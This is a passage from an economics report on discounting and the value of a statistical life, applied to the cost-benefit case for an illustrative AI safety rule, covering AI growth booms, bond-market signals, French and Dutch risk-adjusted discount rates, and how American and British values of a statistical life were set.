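Suppose an analyst rejects the official forecasts and expects AI to raise growth to 10 percent a year. With δ at 0.5 percent and μ at 1, the Ramsey rate is 0.5 + 1 × 10 = 10.5 percent. A benefit ten years away then keeps 37 percent of its value. At the old British rate of 3.5 percent, it keeps 71 percent. The British rate includes an allowance for catastrophic risk that the 10.5 percent rate lacks, and without that allowance the benefit keeps 78 percent.

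An analyst who expects AI to raise growth can easily include that growth in a policy's benefits but forget to include it in the discount rate. For example, a policy that speeds up the use of AI might bring a benefit that grows in line with the economy and is worth $1 billion at today's income. After 30 years of 10 percent growth, people are 17 times richer and the benefit is worth $17.4 billion. Its present value is $6.2 billion at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, but about $0.9 billion at 10.5 percent, which reflects the faster growth. On the analyst's own assumptions, the $6.2 billion figure is seven times too high, because using the lower rate amounts to valuing a dollar for people 17 times richer than today as if they were only modestly better off.

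Opponents of a safety rule could use the mistake to exaggerate what the country loses if AI arrives later. Supporters of the example rule could also use it, by letting the VSL grow with income at 10 percent a year while discounting at the American rate of 3 percent, which gives a benefit of $719 billion.

Freeman and Groom found a milder version of this problem in ordinary appraisals, where some British departments assume growth in their benefits that does not match the 2 percent in the discount rate. They propose bringing forward the five-yearly review of the rate if growth forecasts change substantially or bond yields move well away from the official rate. Under that arrangement, the discount rate would eventually reflect a real AI boom, but only after forecasters had accepted it.

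The opposite mistake is to raise the discount rate to reflect an AI growth boom without also raising the value of the benefits. With a 10.5 percent rate and a fixed VSL, the example rule's benefit falls to $5.0 billion, and the rule fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. This assumes that people 17 times richer than we are would pay no more than we do to avoid a given risk of death.

### The net discount rate on lives

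How much more they would pay depends on the income elasticity of the VSL, written η. If η is 1, a 10 percent rise in income raises the VSL by 10 percent. If it is 0.5, the VSL rises by about 5 percent. The VSL therefore grows at about ηg a year while the discount rate is δ + μg, and the difference is the net rate at which the value of a future life saved shrinks:

net rate on lives = δ + μg − ηg = δ + (μ − η)g

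If η equals μ, the growth terms cancel and only δ is left, however fast the economy grows. The Treasury's old health rate, which left out μg, was based on this assumption.

If η is smaller than μ, growth makes future lives count for less, and a boom makes them count for much less. If η is larger, the net rate can fall below zero, in which case preventing a death in 30 years is worth more than preventing one today. The table applies this to the example rule, with δ at 0.5 percent and μ at 1. The figures come from the full calculation because the formula above is an approximation that becomes less accurate at high growth rates.

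| Income elasticity of the VSL (η) | Benefit today if growth is 1.5% | Benefit today if growth is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed VSL) | $55.2 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 0.5 | $69.0 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 1 | $86.3 billion | $87.3 billion |
| 1.5 | $107.9 billion | $364.6 billion |

The choice of η changes the benefit by a factor of two at ordinary growth and by a factor of more than 70 in a boom. The rule passes on every line at ordinary growth, but in a boom it fails if η is much below 0.5.

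Estimates of η vary widely. In a widely cited 2003 review of wage studies from around the world, W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy put it at about 0.5 to 0.6. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who followed American wages from 1940 to 1980, estimated 1.5 to 1.7. Part of the gap may reflect the difference between comparing rich and poor workers at one time and following a whole country as it gets richer. The second method is closer to what an analyst of the far future needs, but Costa and Kahn's estimate comes from a single country and period.

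Freeman and Groom suggest a growth rate of 2 percent a year for the value of health. This implies an η of 1 with the old g of 2 percent, and about 1.3 with their new g of 1.5 percent. Because 1.3 is close to their μ of 1.25, the growth term nearly cancels, as it did in the old health rate.

None of these estimates covers a rise in income close to 17-fold. After 30 years of 10 percent growth, the VSL would reach $174 million at an η of 1 and $729 million at 1.5. Nobody has observed large numbers of people that rich making choices about risk. An analyst could reasonably choose η on ethical grounds instead, setting it equal to μ so that a life counts the same, apart from δ, whether the person saved is rich or poor. It is better to state this value choice explicitly than to leave it implicit in an elasticity.

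The cancelling also depends on who gets richer. The g in the Ramsey rule is an average, and an AI boom could raise it mainly by enriching the owners of AI companies. If most households' consumption grew by only 1.5 percent a year, their willingness to pay for safety would grow slowly too, and the right discount rate for benefits that go to them would be near 2 percent rather than 10.5 percent. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to think carefully about whether to use mean or median consumption when it weights gains to rich and poor people. The two could differ greatly in such a boom.

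### What interest rates say about AI expectations

If a boom raises the discount rate, it should also raise interest rates as soon as investors see it coming. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this link to examine whether financial markets expect AI to transform the world. The abbreviations stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.

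They argue that long-term real interest rates rise whether people expect AI to bring a boom or a catastrophe. People who expect to be many times richer in 20 years want to spend some of that money now, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect AI to kill everyone by then also have little reason to save. Either way, there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, which pushes rates up. In the Ramsey rule, a boom raises μg, and a yearly chance of extinction is added directly to the rate, as the UK's L was once meant to be.

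Researchers compared inflation-adjusted interest rates and growth across countries and found that higher expected growth tends to go with higher rates. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about 30 years.

Real yields on 30-year British government bonds have since risen to 2.2 percent, still an ordinary level. With δ at 0.5 percent and μ at 1, that yield corresponds to growth of 1.7 percent a year.

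The inference is strongest against the view that markets think a transformation is likely, and weak against the view that they give it a modest chance. Suppose the 30-year yield would be 2.2 percent without AI, and investors then see a 10 percent chance of extinction before the bond pays out. The bond is worth 10 percent less to them, but over 30 years that raises the yield only to about 2.6 percent. A 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth raises it to about 2.5 percent. A 50 percent chance of extinction would raise it to about 4.6 percent, which would be easy to notice.

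A change of a few tenths of a percentage point in interest rates is hard to separate from the effects of other causes. The OBR notes that the ordinary 10-year British yield, which includes expected inflation, moved between about 4.5 and 5.5 percent after March 2026, a period that included a jump in energy prices. CBO expects US rates to stay above their average for the past decade because of larger federal debt and faster productivity growth, and only the productivity growth is related to AI.

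Investors who held such a belief might also not act on it. A bet on a boom pays when everyone is rich and the winnings matter least, and nobody would be left to collect on a bet on extinction. A defender of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish could point out that the bet pays much earlier, as soon as other investors come to the same view and bond prices fall, but that could take years.

Fear of AI can also lower interest rates. A worker who thinks AI will take their job, or who expects a disaster that leaves survivors poor, has reason to save more. More saving lowers rates, as the rare-disaster term does in Freeman and Groom's formula. Low rates could therefore mean that investors expect nothing unusual from AI, or that they expect a mixture of good and bad outcomes whose effects on rates cancel.

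Bond yields are a fair guide to the discount rate for ordinary projects but a poor guide to the probability of an AI catastrophe. An analyst who gives a growth boom a 10 percent chance should average the present values with and without the boom, rather than the two discount rates. This adds only about 0.3 percentage points to a 30-year rate near 2 percent.

Averaging works only if the policy's benefits are equally likely with and without the boom. A catastrophe in year 30 probably requires very capable AI, which would also cause the boom. If so, nearly all the deaths that the example rule prevents would occur in the fast-growing future, and the analyst should use that future's growth rate, not the average. This cuts the benefit to $5.0 billion if the VSL is fixed, but makes almost no difference if η equals μ.

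### When a policy changes growth itself

Every calculation so far has taken growth as given and estimated the value of a small benefit to people in the resulting future. A policy that speeds up or slows down AI could change growth itself, in which case there is no single correct discount rate.

Suppose a policy raises growth from 1.5 to 10 percent a year for ten years. If consumption per person starts at 100, it reaches 116 in year 10 without the policy and 259 with it, a gain of 143. The Ramsey discount rate is 2 percent without the policy, which makes the gain worth 118 today, and 10.5 percent with it, which makes the gain worth 53. Because the gain is so large, the lower rate is right only for the first extra dollar of consumption and the higher rate only for the last.

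The analyst can avoid this problem by comparing wellbeing in the two futures instead of using the discount rate. With μ at 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption. The analyst takes the difference between the logarithms of year-10 consumption with and without the policy, discounts it by δ alone, and converts the result into money using the wellbeing value of an extra dollar today. This gives 77, which lies between the two wrong answers. A full analysis repeats these steps for every year and adds the results.

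Freeman and Groom recommend this kind of explicit welfare analysis for the largest projects, which they accept may change the economy's growth rate. For AI, the analysis would also have to include the chance, in each year of each possible future, that a catastrophe has killed some or all of the people whose consumption it counts. It would then count both the consumption lost for a while when a safety rule delays the boom by a few years and the better chance that people are alive to enjoy what follows. An ordinary present value could include the lost consumption but miss most of the benefit from the better chance of survival.

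The method still depends on value choices, and it makes μ more important, because μ determines how much a boom is worth. Extra consumption can add to wellbeing without limit if μ is 1, but if μ is 1.25, the gain in any year can never be worth more than four years of today's consumption, before applying δ, however rich people become. For people 17 times richer than we are, the gain is worth about 2.9 years of today's consumption if μ is 1 and about 2.0 if it is 1.25.

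Freeman and Groom chose a μ of 1.25 from a range of 1 to 1.5, using evidence about people whose incomes differ far less than incomes before and after an AI boom would. The choice barely matters when appraising a hospital. But for a policy that trades a faster boom against a higher chance of catastrophe, raising μ from 1 to 1.25 cuts the value of the boom by almost a third, so a smaller increase in risk is enough to outweigh it.

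## Risk-adjusted discount rates in France and the Netherlands

Under the Ramsey rule, the value of a future dollar depends on how rich people will be on average. An AI catastrophe could leave people much poorer than that average, and an AI boom could leave them much richer, so a policy's value also depends on which of those futures it pays off in. French and Dutch guidance accounts for this by adding a risk premium to the discount rate. Under the current defaults, the example rule's benefit is worth $38.9 billion in France and $43.7 billion in the Netherlands, and the example rule passes in both.

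### Why a benefit in bad times is worth more

Suppose consumption per person is 100 today and is equally likely to be 100 or 200 in 30 years. With μ at 1 and no pure time preference, an extra dollar in 30 years is worth a dollar today if consumption is still 100, and 50 cents if it has doubled. A project that pays $1 in either case is therefore worth 75 cents today, which corresponds to a discount rate of 0.96 percent a year.

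Another project's payments rise and fall with consumption, so it pays 67 cents in the poor future and $1.33 in the rich one. It also pays $1 on average, but it is worth only 67 cents today because most of the money arrives in the rich future, when people need it less. Its discount rate is therefore 1.36 percent. A project that pays $2 in the poor future and nothing in the rich one is worth $1 today, so its discount rate is zero.

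Economists summarise this in a formula:

r = risk-free rate + β × risk premium

Beta (β) measures how strongly a project's benefits move with the economy. If β is 1, a 1 percent rise in income per person raises the benefits by 1 percent. In the example, the steady project has a β of 0 and a rate of 0.96 percent. The project that moves with consumption has a β of 1, so its risk premium is 0.40 percentage points. The project that pays only in the poor future has a negative β.

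### The argument for ignoring risk

Arrow and Lind's 1970 argument that governments can ignore the risk of a public project amounts to setting β at zero. If a project is equally likely to gain or lose $1 billion and 100 million taxpayers share the result equally, each gains or loses $10. With μ at 1, a taxpayer who spends $50,000 a year would pay about a tenth of a cent to avoid the gamble, so together they would pay about $100,000. With more taxpayers, the total would be smaller.

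The argument fails for a project whose returns rise and fall with the economy. Suppose the project loses money in bad years, when everyone's spending is 5 percent lower, and makes money in good years, when spending is 5 percent higher. Each taxpayer would then pay about 50 cents to avoid it, or $50 million in total.

The economist Anthony Fisher raised a different objection in 1973. A government can divide a financial loss among taxpayers, but everyone who breathes polluted air suffers the full harm. Both objections apply to a large AI catastrophe.

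Arrow and Lind's argument is still a reasonable approximation for small projects with little connection to the business cycle. But a β of zero is not a cautious choice for every project, because it removes both the penalty for projects that do badly in a recession and the extra credit for measures that help most in one.

### The French formula

In 2013 a working group chaired by the economist Émile Quinet recommended a French rate of 2.5 percent + β × 2 percent until 2070, and 1.5 percent + β × 3 percent after that. An expert committee revised the first part in 2021. For the years to 2070, the formula is now:

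r = 1.2% + β × 2%

Analysts who do not know β set it at 1, so the default fell from 4.5 to 3.2 percent.

The committee also published a formula for how fast a project's expected benefits grow:

yearly growth of benefits = β × 1.15% + (β² / 2) × 0.9%

The two formulas should be used together because a benefit that moves with the economy also grows with it. At a β of 1, benefits grow by 1.6 percent a year, which offsets half of the 3.2 percent discount rate. For the example rule, applying the 3.2 percent rate alone gives $38.9 billion, while also letting the benefit grow, as it would if the VSL rose in line with income, gives $62.6 billion.

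Flood protection is a useful French precedent for valuing a rule that prevents disasters. A 2018 guide set the β for flood protection at zero. Maurice, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Taux d'actualisation pour les projets de prévention d'inondation*, changed it to 1 until someone studies the data on French flood damage. They reason that the damage depends partly on the state of the economy when the flood comes. Their recommended rate, after subtracting the growth of benefits, is 1.6 percent, compared with 1.2 percent if β is zero. The choice of β therefore changes this net rate by 0.4 percentage points, while the headline rates of 3.2 and 1.2 percent differ by 2 points.

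The rates for the period after 2070 were still under review in September 2025. Committee minutes from France Stratégie (2023), the government's policy-analysis body, record a proposal of 0.6 percent + β × 2.5 percent for 2071 to 2170. Uncertainty about long-run growth makes a guaranteed benefit more valuable and a benefit that depends on growth less valuable. The proposal would halve the rate at a β of 0, from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, but lower it only from 3.2 to 3.1 percent at a β of 1.

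### The Dutch rates

Dutch officials start from the return households require on everything they own. CPB's *Een risicogewogen discontovoet voor de Nederlandse economie* (2015), a note from the government's economic forecasting bureau, estimated this return at about 8 percent for shares, 2.6 percent for homes and other property, and less than 1 percent for bonds and deposits. The weighted average was about 3 percent, which became the Dutch rate in 2015. Analysts had previously used 5.5 percent, and the example rule almost exactly breaks even at that rate.

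A new working group reviews the Dutch discount rate about every five years. The rate fell to 2.25 percent in 2020. The latest group, Werkgroep discontovoet (2025), recommended 2.8 percent for the first 35 years and 1.8 percent after that. The cabinet accepted all the group's recommendations, according to a letter to parliament, *Waardering van risico's bij publieke investeringsprojecten* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). The new rates have applied since January 2026.

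The long-run rate is lower mainly because of evidence that investors require a smaller return on property over very long periods. The size of the cut is based on British data, although property makes up more than half of Dutch households' net wealth. The cut raises the present value of a $100 billion benefit in 100 years from $6.3 billion to $11.9 billion.

The group set the risk-free rate at zero, so the whole 2.8 percent is a risk premium. If an analyst could use a β of 0 for the example rule, the discount rate would be zero and the benefit would keep its full value of $100 billion.

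In practice Dutch analysts have little freedom to choose β. The standard rate of 2.8 percent applies to all policies, with two exceptions. Costs that the government can hardly avoid once it has built something, such as dike maintenance, are discounted at 2.2 percent, based on a β of 0.8. Benefits that grow much faster than the economy, mainly from reducing traffic congestion, are discounted at 4.2 percent, based on a β of 1.5. Both exceptions make a project look worse, since they raise the present value of its costs or lower that of its benefits. Neither covers benefits that arrive in bad times, so the benefits of an AI safety rule would be discounted at the standard rate.

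The β for congestion shows how rough these numbers can be. The working group took 16 estimates from road studies and found that the benefits were on average 2.7 times as large in a high-growth scenario as in a low-growth one. The growth rate was 1.8 times as high (2.0 percent instead of 1.1 percent), and dividing 2.7 by 1.8 gives a β of 1.5. But after 30 years the faster-growing economy would be only about 30 percent larger than the other. If the β were measured against the size of the economy, as in the French definition, it would be well above 1.5.

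| Basis | Discount rate | Benefit of the example rule today | Benefit minus $20 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2013 default (β = 1) | 4.5% | $26.7 billion | +$6.7 billion |
| France, current default (β = 1) | 3.2% | $38.9 billion | +$18.9 billion |
| France, current default, benefit growing 1.6% a year | 3.2% | $62.6 billion | +$42.6 billion |
| France, β = 0 | 1.2% | $69.9 billion | +$49.9 billion |
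| Netherlands, before 2015 | 5.5% | $20.1 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| Netherlands, current default (β = 1) | 2.8% | $43.7 billion | +$23.7 billion |
| Netherlands, β = 0 | 0% | $100 billion | +$80 billion |

### How far ministries use the rates

French ministries have often lacked a β to put in the formula. According to a note published by France Stratégie (2025), ministries that wrote their own guides under the 2013 rates used the uniform 4.5 percent when they had neither advice from France Stratégie nor a relevant study. In *Méthodologies de prise en compte d'évènements à des échéances différentes*, a report for the economy ministry's advisory council, Desfosses, Hennion and Kahn (2025) found only limited use of discount rates and the climate β in recent evaluations. Revisions also spread slowly. The recommendations for flood projects did not adopt the 2021 formula until September 2025.

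The default β of 1 has more influence. France Stratégie (2025) reports that the official French value of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide rises by 3.2 percent a year, from €256 in 2025 to €771 in 2060. Anyone who uses that value is implicitly using a β of 1.

Dutch analysts produce more than 100 cost-benefit studies a year. They told the working group that they apply the exceptions in different ways and sometimes argue with their clients about the lower rate for costs. The group therefore made the special rates the default for these costs and benefits. Analysts who depart from them must give well-supported reasons and show how much difference the departure makes.

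The working group also warns that the discount rate has no effect on items that analysts list without a price. If a Dutch study described the risk of an AI catastrophe only in words, changing the rate from 2.8 percent to zero would not change the study's total.

### The climate beta

An analyst who wants to use something other than the French default for an AI rule has to argue for a particular β. Climate economists have already had this argument. For example, *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) examines whether cutting emissions helps most in a rich future or a poor one.

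In the 2015 version of the paper, Dietz and colleagues show that β is positive if the main uncertainty is how fast technology will raise incomes. A richer world has more output for warming to damage, so cutting emissions does the most good when people are rich. β is negative if the main uncertainty is how strongly the climate responds to carbon and how much harm the warming does. Severe warming then makes people poor, so cutting emissions works as insurance.

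Dietz and colleagues tested the two effects in DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. The growth effect was stronger, and β was close to 1 for benefits up to about a century away. They conclude that cutting emissions has no insurance value and that a fairly high discount rate is right. But a higher β also means the expected benefits grow faster, and in their model this outweighs the higher rate, so cutting emissions becomes more valuable.

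For AI, β is probably positive if the main uncertainty is how much AI will raise incomes, and negative if it is whether AI will cause a disaster that makes people poor. The case for a negative β could be stronger than for climate, because an AI disaster could do most of its economic damage at once. But there is no accepted AI counterpart to DICE for comparing the two effects.

### Three kinds of AI safety measure

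Some measures would help most in an economic collapse, such as a rule that could require banks and power companies to be able to keep operating if their AI systems fail. Gollier (2022), in *Taux d'actualisation intergénérationnel*, lists hospitals, strategic stockpiles and prevention as examples of public spending where insurance matters. With a β of −1, the French formula gives a discount rate of −0.8 percent, so a benefit in 30 years is worth more than the same benefit today. The negative premium that Freeman and Groom propose for social insurance in Britain is milder, equivalent to a French β of −0.25.

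Other measures, such as a testing standard that prevents costly faults in AI products, become more valuable as the economy uses more AI. The standard's β might therefore be 2. The French discount rate would then be 5.2 percent, but the expected benefits would grow by 4.1 percent a year.

The table applies these illustrative values to a benefit the size of the example rule's.

| β | Discount rate | Yearly growth of benefits | Value today, using the rate alone | Value today, using both |
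|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.8% | −0.7% | $127.2 billion | $103.1 billion |
| 0 | 1.2% | 0% | $69.9 billion | $69.9 billion |
| 1 | 3.2% | 1.6% | $38.9 billion | $62.6 billion |
| 2 | 5.2% | 4.1% | $21.9 billion | $73.0 billion |

If the analyst uses the discount rate alone, a higher β always lowers the value. If the benefits also grow, the value is lower at a β of 1 than at 0, then rises again at 2, as in the climate model. But the growth formula describes ordinary economic fluctuations and would be unreliable for growth of 10 percent a year.

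The example rule does not clearly belong to either group, because its benefit is lives saved. If the number of deaths does not depend on the state of the economy, the benefit varies with the economy only through the VSL, and β equals η, the income elasticity of the VSL. An η of 1 therefore supports the French default, while an η of zero would support a β of zero.

The formula stops working for extinction. β compares percentage changes in a project's benefits with percentage changes in income, and after extinction there is no income. The formula also implies that an extra dollar has infinite value at extinction, because the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption falls to zero, even though nobody would be alive to spend it.

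Official guidance was not designed for extinction risk. The Werkgroep discontovoet notes that the welfare model behind the Ramsey rule assumes there will always be future citizens. Caisse des Dépôts (2013), a French public financial institution, points out that putting risk into the discount rate is valid only if uncertainty about national income is small or shocks to its growth follow a bell curve that stays the same over time. Extinction meets neither condition.

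As an alternative, Caisse des Dépôts describes adjusting the benefit for risk first and then discounting it at the risk-free rate. This works for a deep depression, but an analyst assessing extinction risk still has to decide what humanity's survival is worth, which cannot be derived from β.

### Value choices in the risk premium

In the Ramsey rule, μ measures both how much people mind inequality between rich and poor generations and how much they mind uncertainty about the future. French experts also used a single value of μ for both when they first estimated a risk premium. A 2011 report led by Gollier, quoted in Geerolf's slides *Le bêta dans l'évaluation socio-économique publique*, estimated a premium of about 3 percent by setting μ at 2, the value it also used for the risk-free rate.

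Using a single number, μ, for both aversion to risk and aversion to inequality over time causes trouble for someone who is very afraid of catastrophe. If growth is 1.5 percent a year, raising μ from 1 to 4 to express that fear also raises the growth term in the discount rate from 1.5 to 6 percent, so benefits to richer descendants count for almost nothing. The Dutch working group describes a newer model that separates the two, in which economists typically set aversion to risk between 4 and 10 and aversion to inequality over time between 0.5 and 1. A defender of the single number can reply that people who did not know which generation they would be born into would see inequality between generations as a risk, and so should treat the two alike.

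The other choice is whether a government should price risk as investors do. In the simplest model, the premium is μ times the variance of growth. The working group estimates that the standard deviation of Dutch growth per person since 1922, excluding the 1940s, is 2.63 percent. With μ at 2, that gives a premium of about 0.14 percentage points, a twentieth of the 2.8 points the Dutch use. A premium of 2.8 points would require a μ of about 40.

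The working group gives market returns a lot of weight because of opportunity costs, but it notes that future generations do not take part in markets. It cites a survey of about 180 academic experts on discounting. Those who thought ethics should play no part in setting the discount rate recommended a rate about 2 percentage points higher than those who thought ethics should decide it.

One explanation for the high market premium is that investors fear rare disasters that hardly show up in the data. Gollier links the French figures of 1.2 and 2 percent to the economist Robert Barro's research on such disasters. If that explanation is right, the premium belongs in the discount rate for an ordinary road but not in the rate for protection against disaster. The French formula allows for this difference if an analyst can justify a negative β for the protection, while the Dutch rules apply 2.8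 percent to both.

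## Where official values of a statistical life come from

The example rule has so far valued each death averted at an illustrative $10 million. American departments now use about $14 million, while Britain's figure is worth roughly $3 million. The rule costs $20 billion. With a 3 percent discount rate, its benefit is $58.5 billion at the American value and $12.4 billion at the British one. Higher American incomes explain some of the gap between the American and British values, but most of it comes from how researchers measured them and which studies officials chose.

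### Wage studies

Most American estimates come from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one kills 4 workers in 100,000 each year and the other kills 8. If the second pays $500 a year more, workers are accepting an extra risk of 4 in 100,000 for $500. Dividing $500 by 0.00004 gives a VSL of $12.5 million.

Jobs differ in many ways besides danger, and dangerous ones are often badly paid because people with better prospects avoid them. Researchers statistically separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of factors such as education, experience and industry. They also have to assume that workers know the risks. A roofer may know the danger of a particular site better than researchers can infer from national statistics, or may badly underestimate it.

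The data on risk have improved. The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, run by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, counts every death at work rather than a sample, and classifies deaths by industry and occupation. Some newer studies follow the same people as they change jobs, to separate the effect of risk on wages from differences between cautious and reckless workers.

### Surveys

The alternative is to ask people what they would pay for a small cut in their risk of death. Surveys can include pensioners and others without jobs, and can describe a risk exactly. They can also cover risks that nobody buys protection against, which would include an AI catastrophe. But the answers are hypothetical, and people find tiny probabilities hard to think about.

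Many people offer the same amount for a large cut in risk as for a small one, which is one sign of trouble. Someone who would pay £50 to lower their risk by 2 in 100,000 has a VSL of £2.5 million, but if they would also pay £50 for a cut of 5 in 100,000, their VSL is £1 million. In a British survey in 1982, more than a third of the people who would pay anything gave the same answer for both sizes of cut.

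### The American figures

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) explains its method in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*. In 2008 it had relied mainly on meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies) and reached a value of $5.8 million per statistical life, in 2007 dollars. It then convened five economists, who unanimously advised using only wage studies from the previous ten years that drew on the new census of deaths.

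DOT found 15 such studies and kept nine. It dropped two because it thought their results, $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars, were implausibly high. It dropped another for measuring risk only by occupation, one for covering only drivers, and two for giving no overall figure. The estimates from the other nine ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million, with a simple average of $9.14 million, which DOT rounded to $9.1 million.

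DOT has kept the nine studies and updates their average with a formula:

VSL now = VSL then × (prices now / prices then) × (real earnings now / real earnings then)^ε

Prices are consumer prices, earnings are the median weekly wage after inflation, and ε is the income elasticity of the VSL (written as η in the section on growth), which DOT sets at 1. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a value of $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The value has risen by 56 percent since 2012 without any new evidence on what people will pay for safety.

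The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same figure. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million for a death in 2026, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. These come from a 2016 review by Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt, who looked for studies of fatal illness as well as injury that met set quality criteria. Their estimates ran from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, and HHS uses the midpoint as its central value. HHS updates these values using the method in *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation* (Robinson, Baxter and Raich, 2021).

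The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on much older evidence. According to EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, its default value is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, based on 21 wage studies and five surveys. All 26 appeared between 1974 and 1991, before the new census of deaths existed. The lowest estimate was $0.9 million (EPA 2017). In an appendix to its guidelines, EPA (2017) acknowledged that the wage data were dated and might reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income".

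The $7.4 million figure accounts only for inflation since 1990. EPA (2016) also adjusted for income growth and arrived at $9.7 million in 2013 dollars, which would be about $14 million today. An analyst who uses the $7.4 million without updating it will value lives at about half what the EPA intends.

For several years, the EPA's air and water offices used different values of a statistical life. In 2004 the air office adopted a lower value of $5.5 million in 1999 dollars, the midpoint of a range from $1 million to $10 million. The EPA never sent that figure for outside scientific review. The water office kept the higher value, according to MSNBC's *How to value life?* (2008), so preventing a death from dirty water counted for more than preventing a death from dirty air. The EPA later went back to a single value.

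All three agencies now use about $14 million, but their figures aren't independent because they all depend heavily on American wage studies. DOT and HHS also update theirs with the same price and earnings data.

### Britain's road-safety value

Britain calls its figure the value of preventing a fatality. Until 1988 the transport department based it mainly on the output lost when someone dies, as American agencies had done in the 1960s. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how willingness to pay replaced this method.

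The 1982 survey, the department's first national attempt, produced 1,103 usable questionnaires. In one question, respondents stated how much they would pay for a car safety feature. The resulting VSL ranged from £500,000 to £2.2 million, depending on the size of the risk reduction and whether the mean or median answer was used. Some members of the department's steering group doubted that the answers were reliable, and the department did not act on the results for years.

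In 1987 the British transport department asked one of its economists, M. Q. Dalvi, to review the evidence. Dalvi thought the middle answers pointed to about £890,000 in 1985 prices, but recommended £500,000, mainly because a higher value would "relatively downgrade the priority given to faster traffic movement". The department adopted £500,000 in 1988. The original British value therefore rests partly on a judgement about how quickly to change road policy, rather than only on measurements of what people would pay.

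The survey behind the current figure is even smaller. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, a report by the transport research organisation TRL, traces the human cost of a road death to a 1999 paper by Trevor Carthy and colleagues, who interviewed 167 people. To avoid asking anyone to put a price on a tiny probability, they first asked what people would pay for a quick cure for a particular injury, and what compensation they would want for enduring it. Then they asked people to choose between treatments for the injury, one of which carried some risk of death. These choices show how much worse people consider death than the injury, and combining them with the first answers gives a value for preventing a death.

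The new survey did not change the official value much. A minister told Parliament that the value was £1.14 million in 2000 prices for both road and rail (Hansard 2002), roughly Dalvi's £500,000 updated for inflation and income. By 2019 it was about £1.8 million. With inflation since then, that is about £2.3 million, or $3 million at $1.30 to the pound.

Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol, argued in 2019 that the UK government's figure was invalid and much too low, according to *Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life* (2019). The London Economic reports that he would replace it with £8.59 million. That would almost close the gap with the United States.

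No official re-estimate has followed. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, brought departments together to consider a large new survey on the value of a year of life. Slides from the project, *A Scoping Study on the Valuation of Risks to Life and Health*, advise against deriving that value from the 1999 data. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework that would make values consistent across departments while letting each keep its own estimation methods.

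Other official values fall between the British and American ones. In 2012 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used pooled surveys from around the world to recommend $3 million in 2005 dollars for its members as a whole and $3.6 million for the European Union. The $3 million would be about $4.9 million today after adjusting for inflation alone. A review for the Government of Canada (2009) recommended about $6.5 million in Canadian dollars, the average from Canadian studies.

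### How the choice of studies moves the number

If DOT had kept all 12 studies that gave an overall figure, its average would have been $12.4 million instead of $9.1 million. The median would have risen only from $9.1 million to $9.4 million. DOT had a reasonable case for dropping the two highest results, one of which even its author called very high. But when officials can reject an estimate as implausible, their view of what is plausible affects the result.

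Other choices lower the estimate. Mrozek and Taylor (2002), in *What Determines the Value of Life?*, pooled the older wage studies and estimated that, if all of them had followed best practice, they would have found a value of $1.5 million to $2.5 million in 1998 dollars, or about $3 million to $5 million today. They thought many researchers had mistaken the generally higher pay in some industries for compensation for danger. Defenders of the higher values reply that the older data measured risk badly, and random errors in measuring risk tend to understate its effect on pay.

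Publication bias can also make the published average too high. A researcher who finds that dangerous jobs pay less than safe ones may assume the analysis is wrong and not publish it, while a very high estimate looks more acceptable. Economists test for this bias by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. If nobody had suppressed any results, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly above and below the precise ones. If they are mostly higher, some low ones are probably missing. The usual correction estimates what a perfectly precise study would have found.

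Hristos Doucouliagos, T. D. Stanley and Margaret Giles applied this correction to wage studies in 2012, and it cut the average VSL by 70 to 80 percent. The same cut would reduce DOT's value to between $2.8 million and $4.3 million, close to the British figure. W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote or co-wrote most of the studies on DOT's list, replied in 2015 that the corrected values are higher in studies that use the new census of deaths, and that the margins of error around the corrected values include the values agencies use. His reply is a good reason not to apply the full cut to DOT's nine studies, but a weaker reason not to apply it to the EPA's 26, which all predate the census.

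The effect of method is hard to separate from that of country, because the low British and OECD values come from surveys and the high American ones mostly from wages. Income per person is about 60 percent higher in the United States than in Britain. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, adjusting for this difference would raise Britain's $3 million to about $5 million, still far below the American $14 million.

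*Value of Statistical Life*, a meta-analysis of seven meta-analyses, gives a central estimate of $8.0 million for the United States, with a 90 percent interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. Official American values are well above that estimate, even after adjusting for inflation. Readers can change the weight on each study in the accompanying code.

### The example rule at official values

The table replaces the illustrative $10 million with official figures and holds each one fixed for 30 years.

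| Basis | VSL | Benefit today at 3% | Benefit today at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK road-safety value, converted | about $3 million | $12.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| OECD value, updated for inflation | about $4.9 million | $20.2 billion | $6.4 billion |
| HHS low | $6.6 million | $27.2 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Illustrative value | $10 million | $41.2 billion | $13.1 billion |
| HHS central | $14.1 million | $58.1 billion | $18.5 billion |
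| DOT | $14.2 million | $58.5 billion | $18.7 billion |
| HHS high | $21.5 million | $88.6 billion | $28.2 billion |

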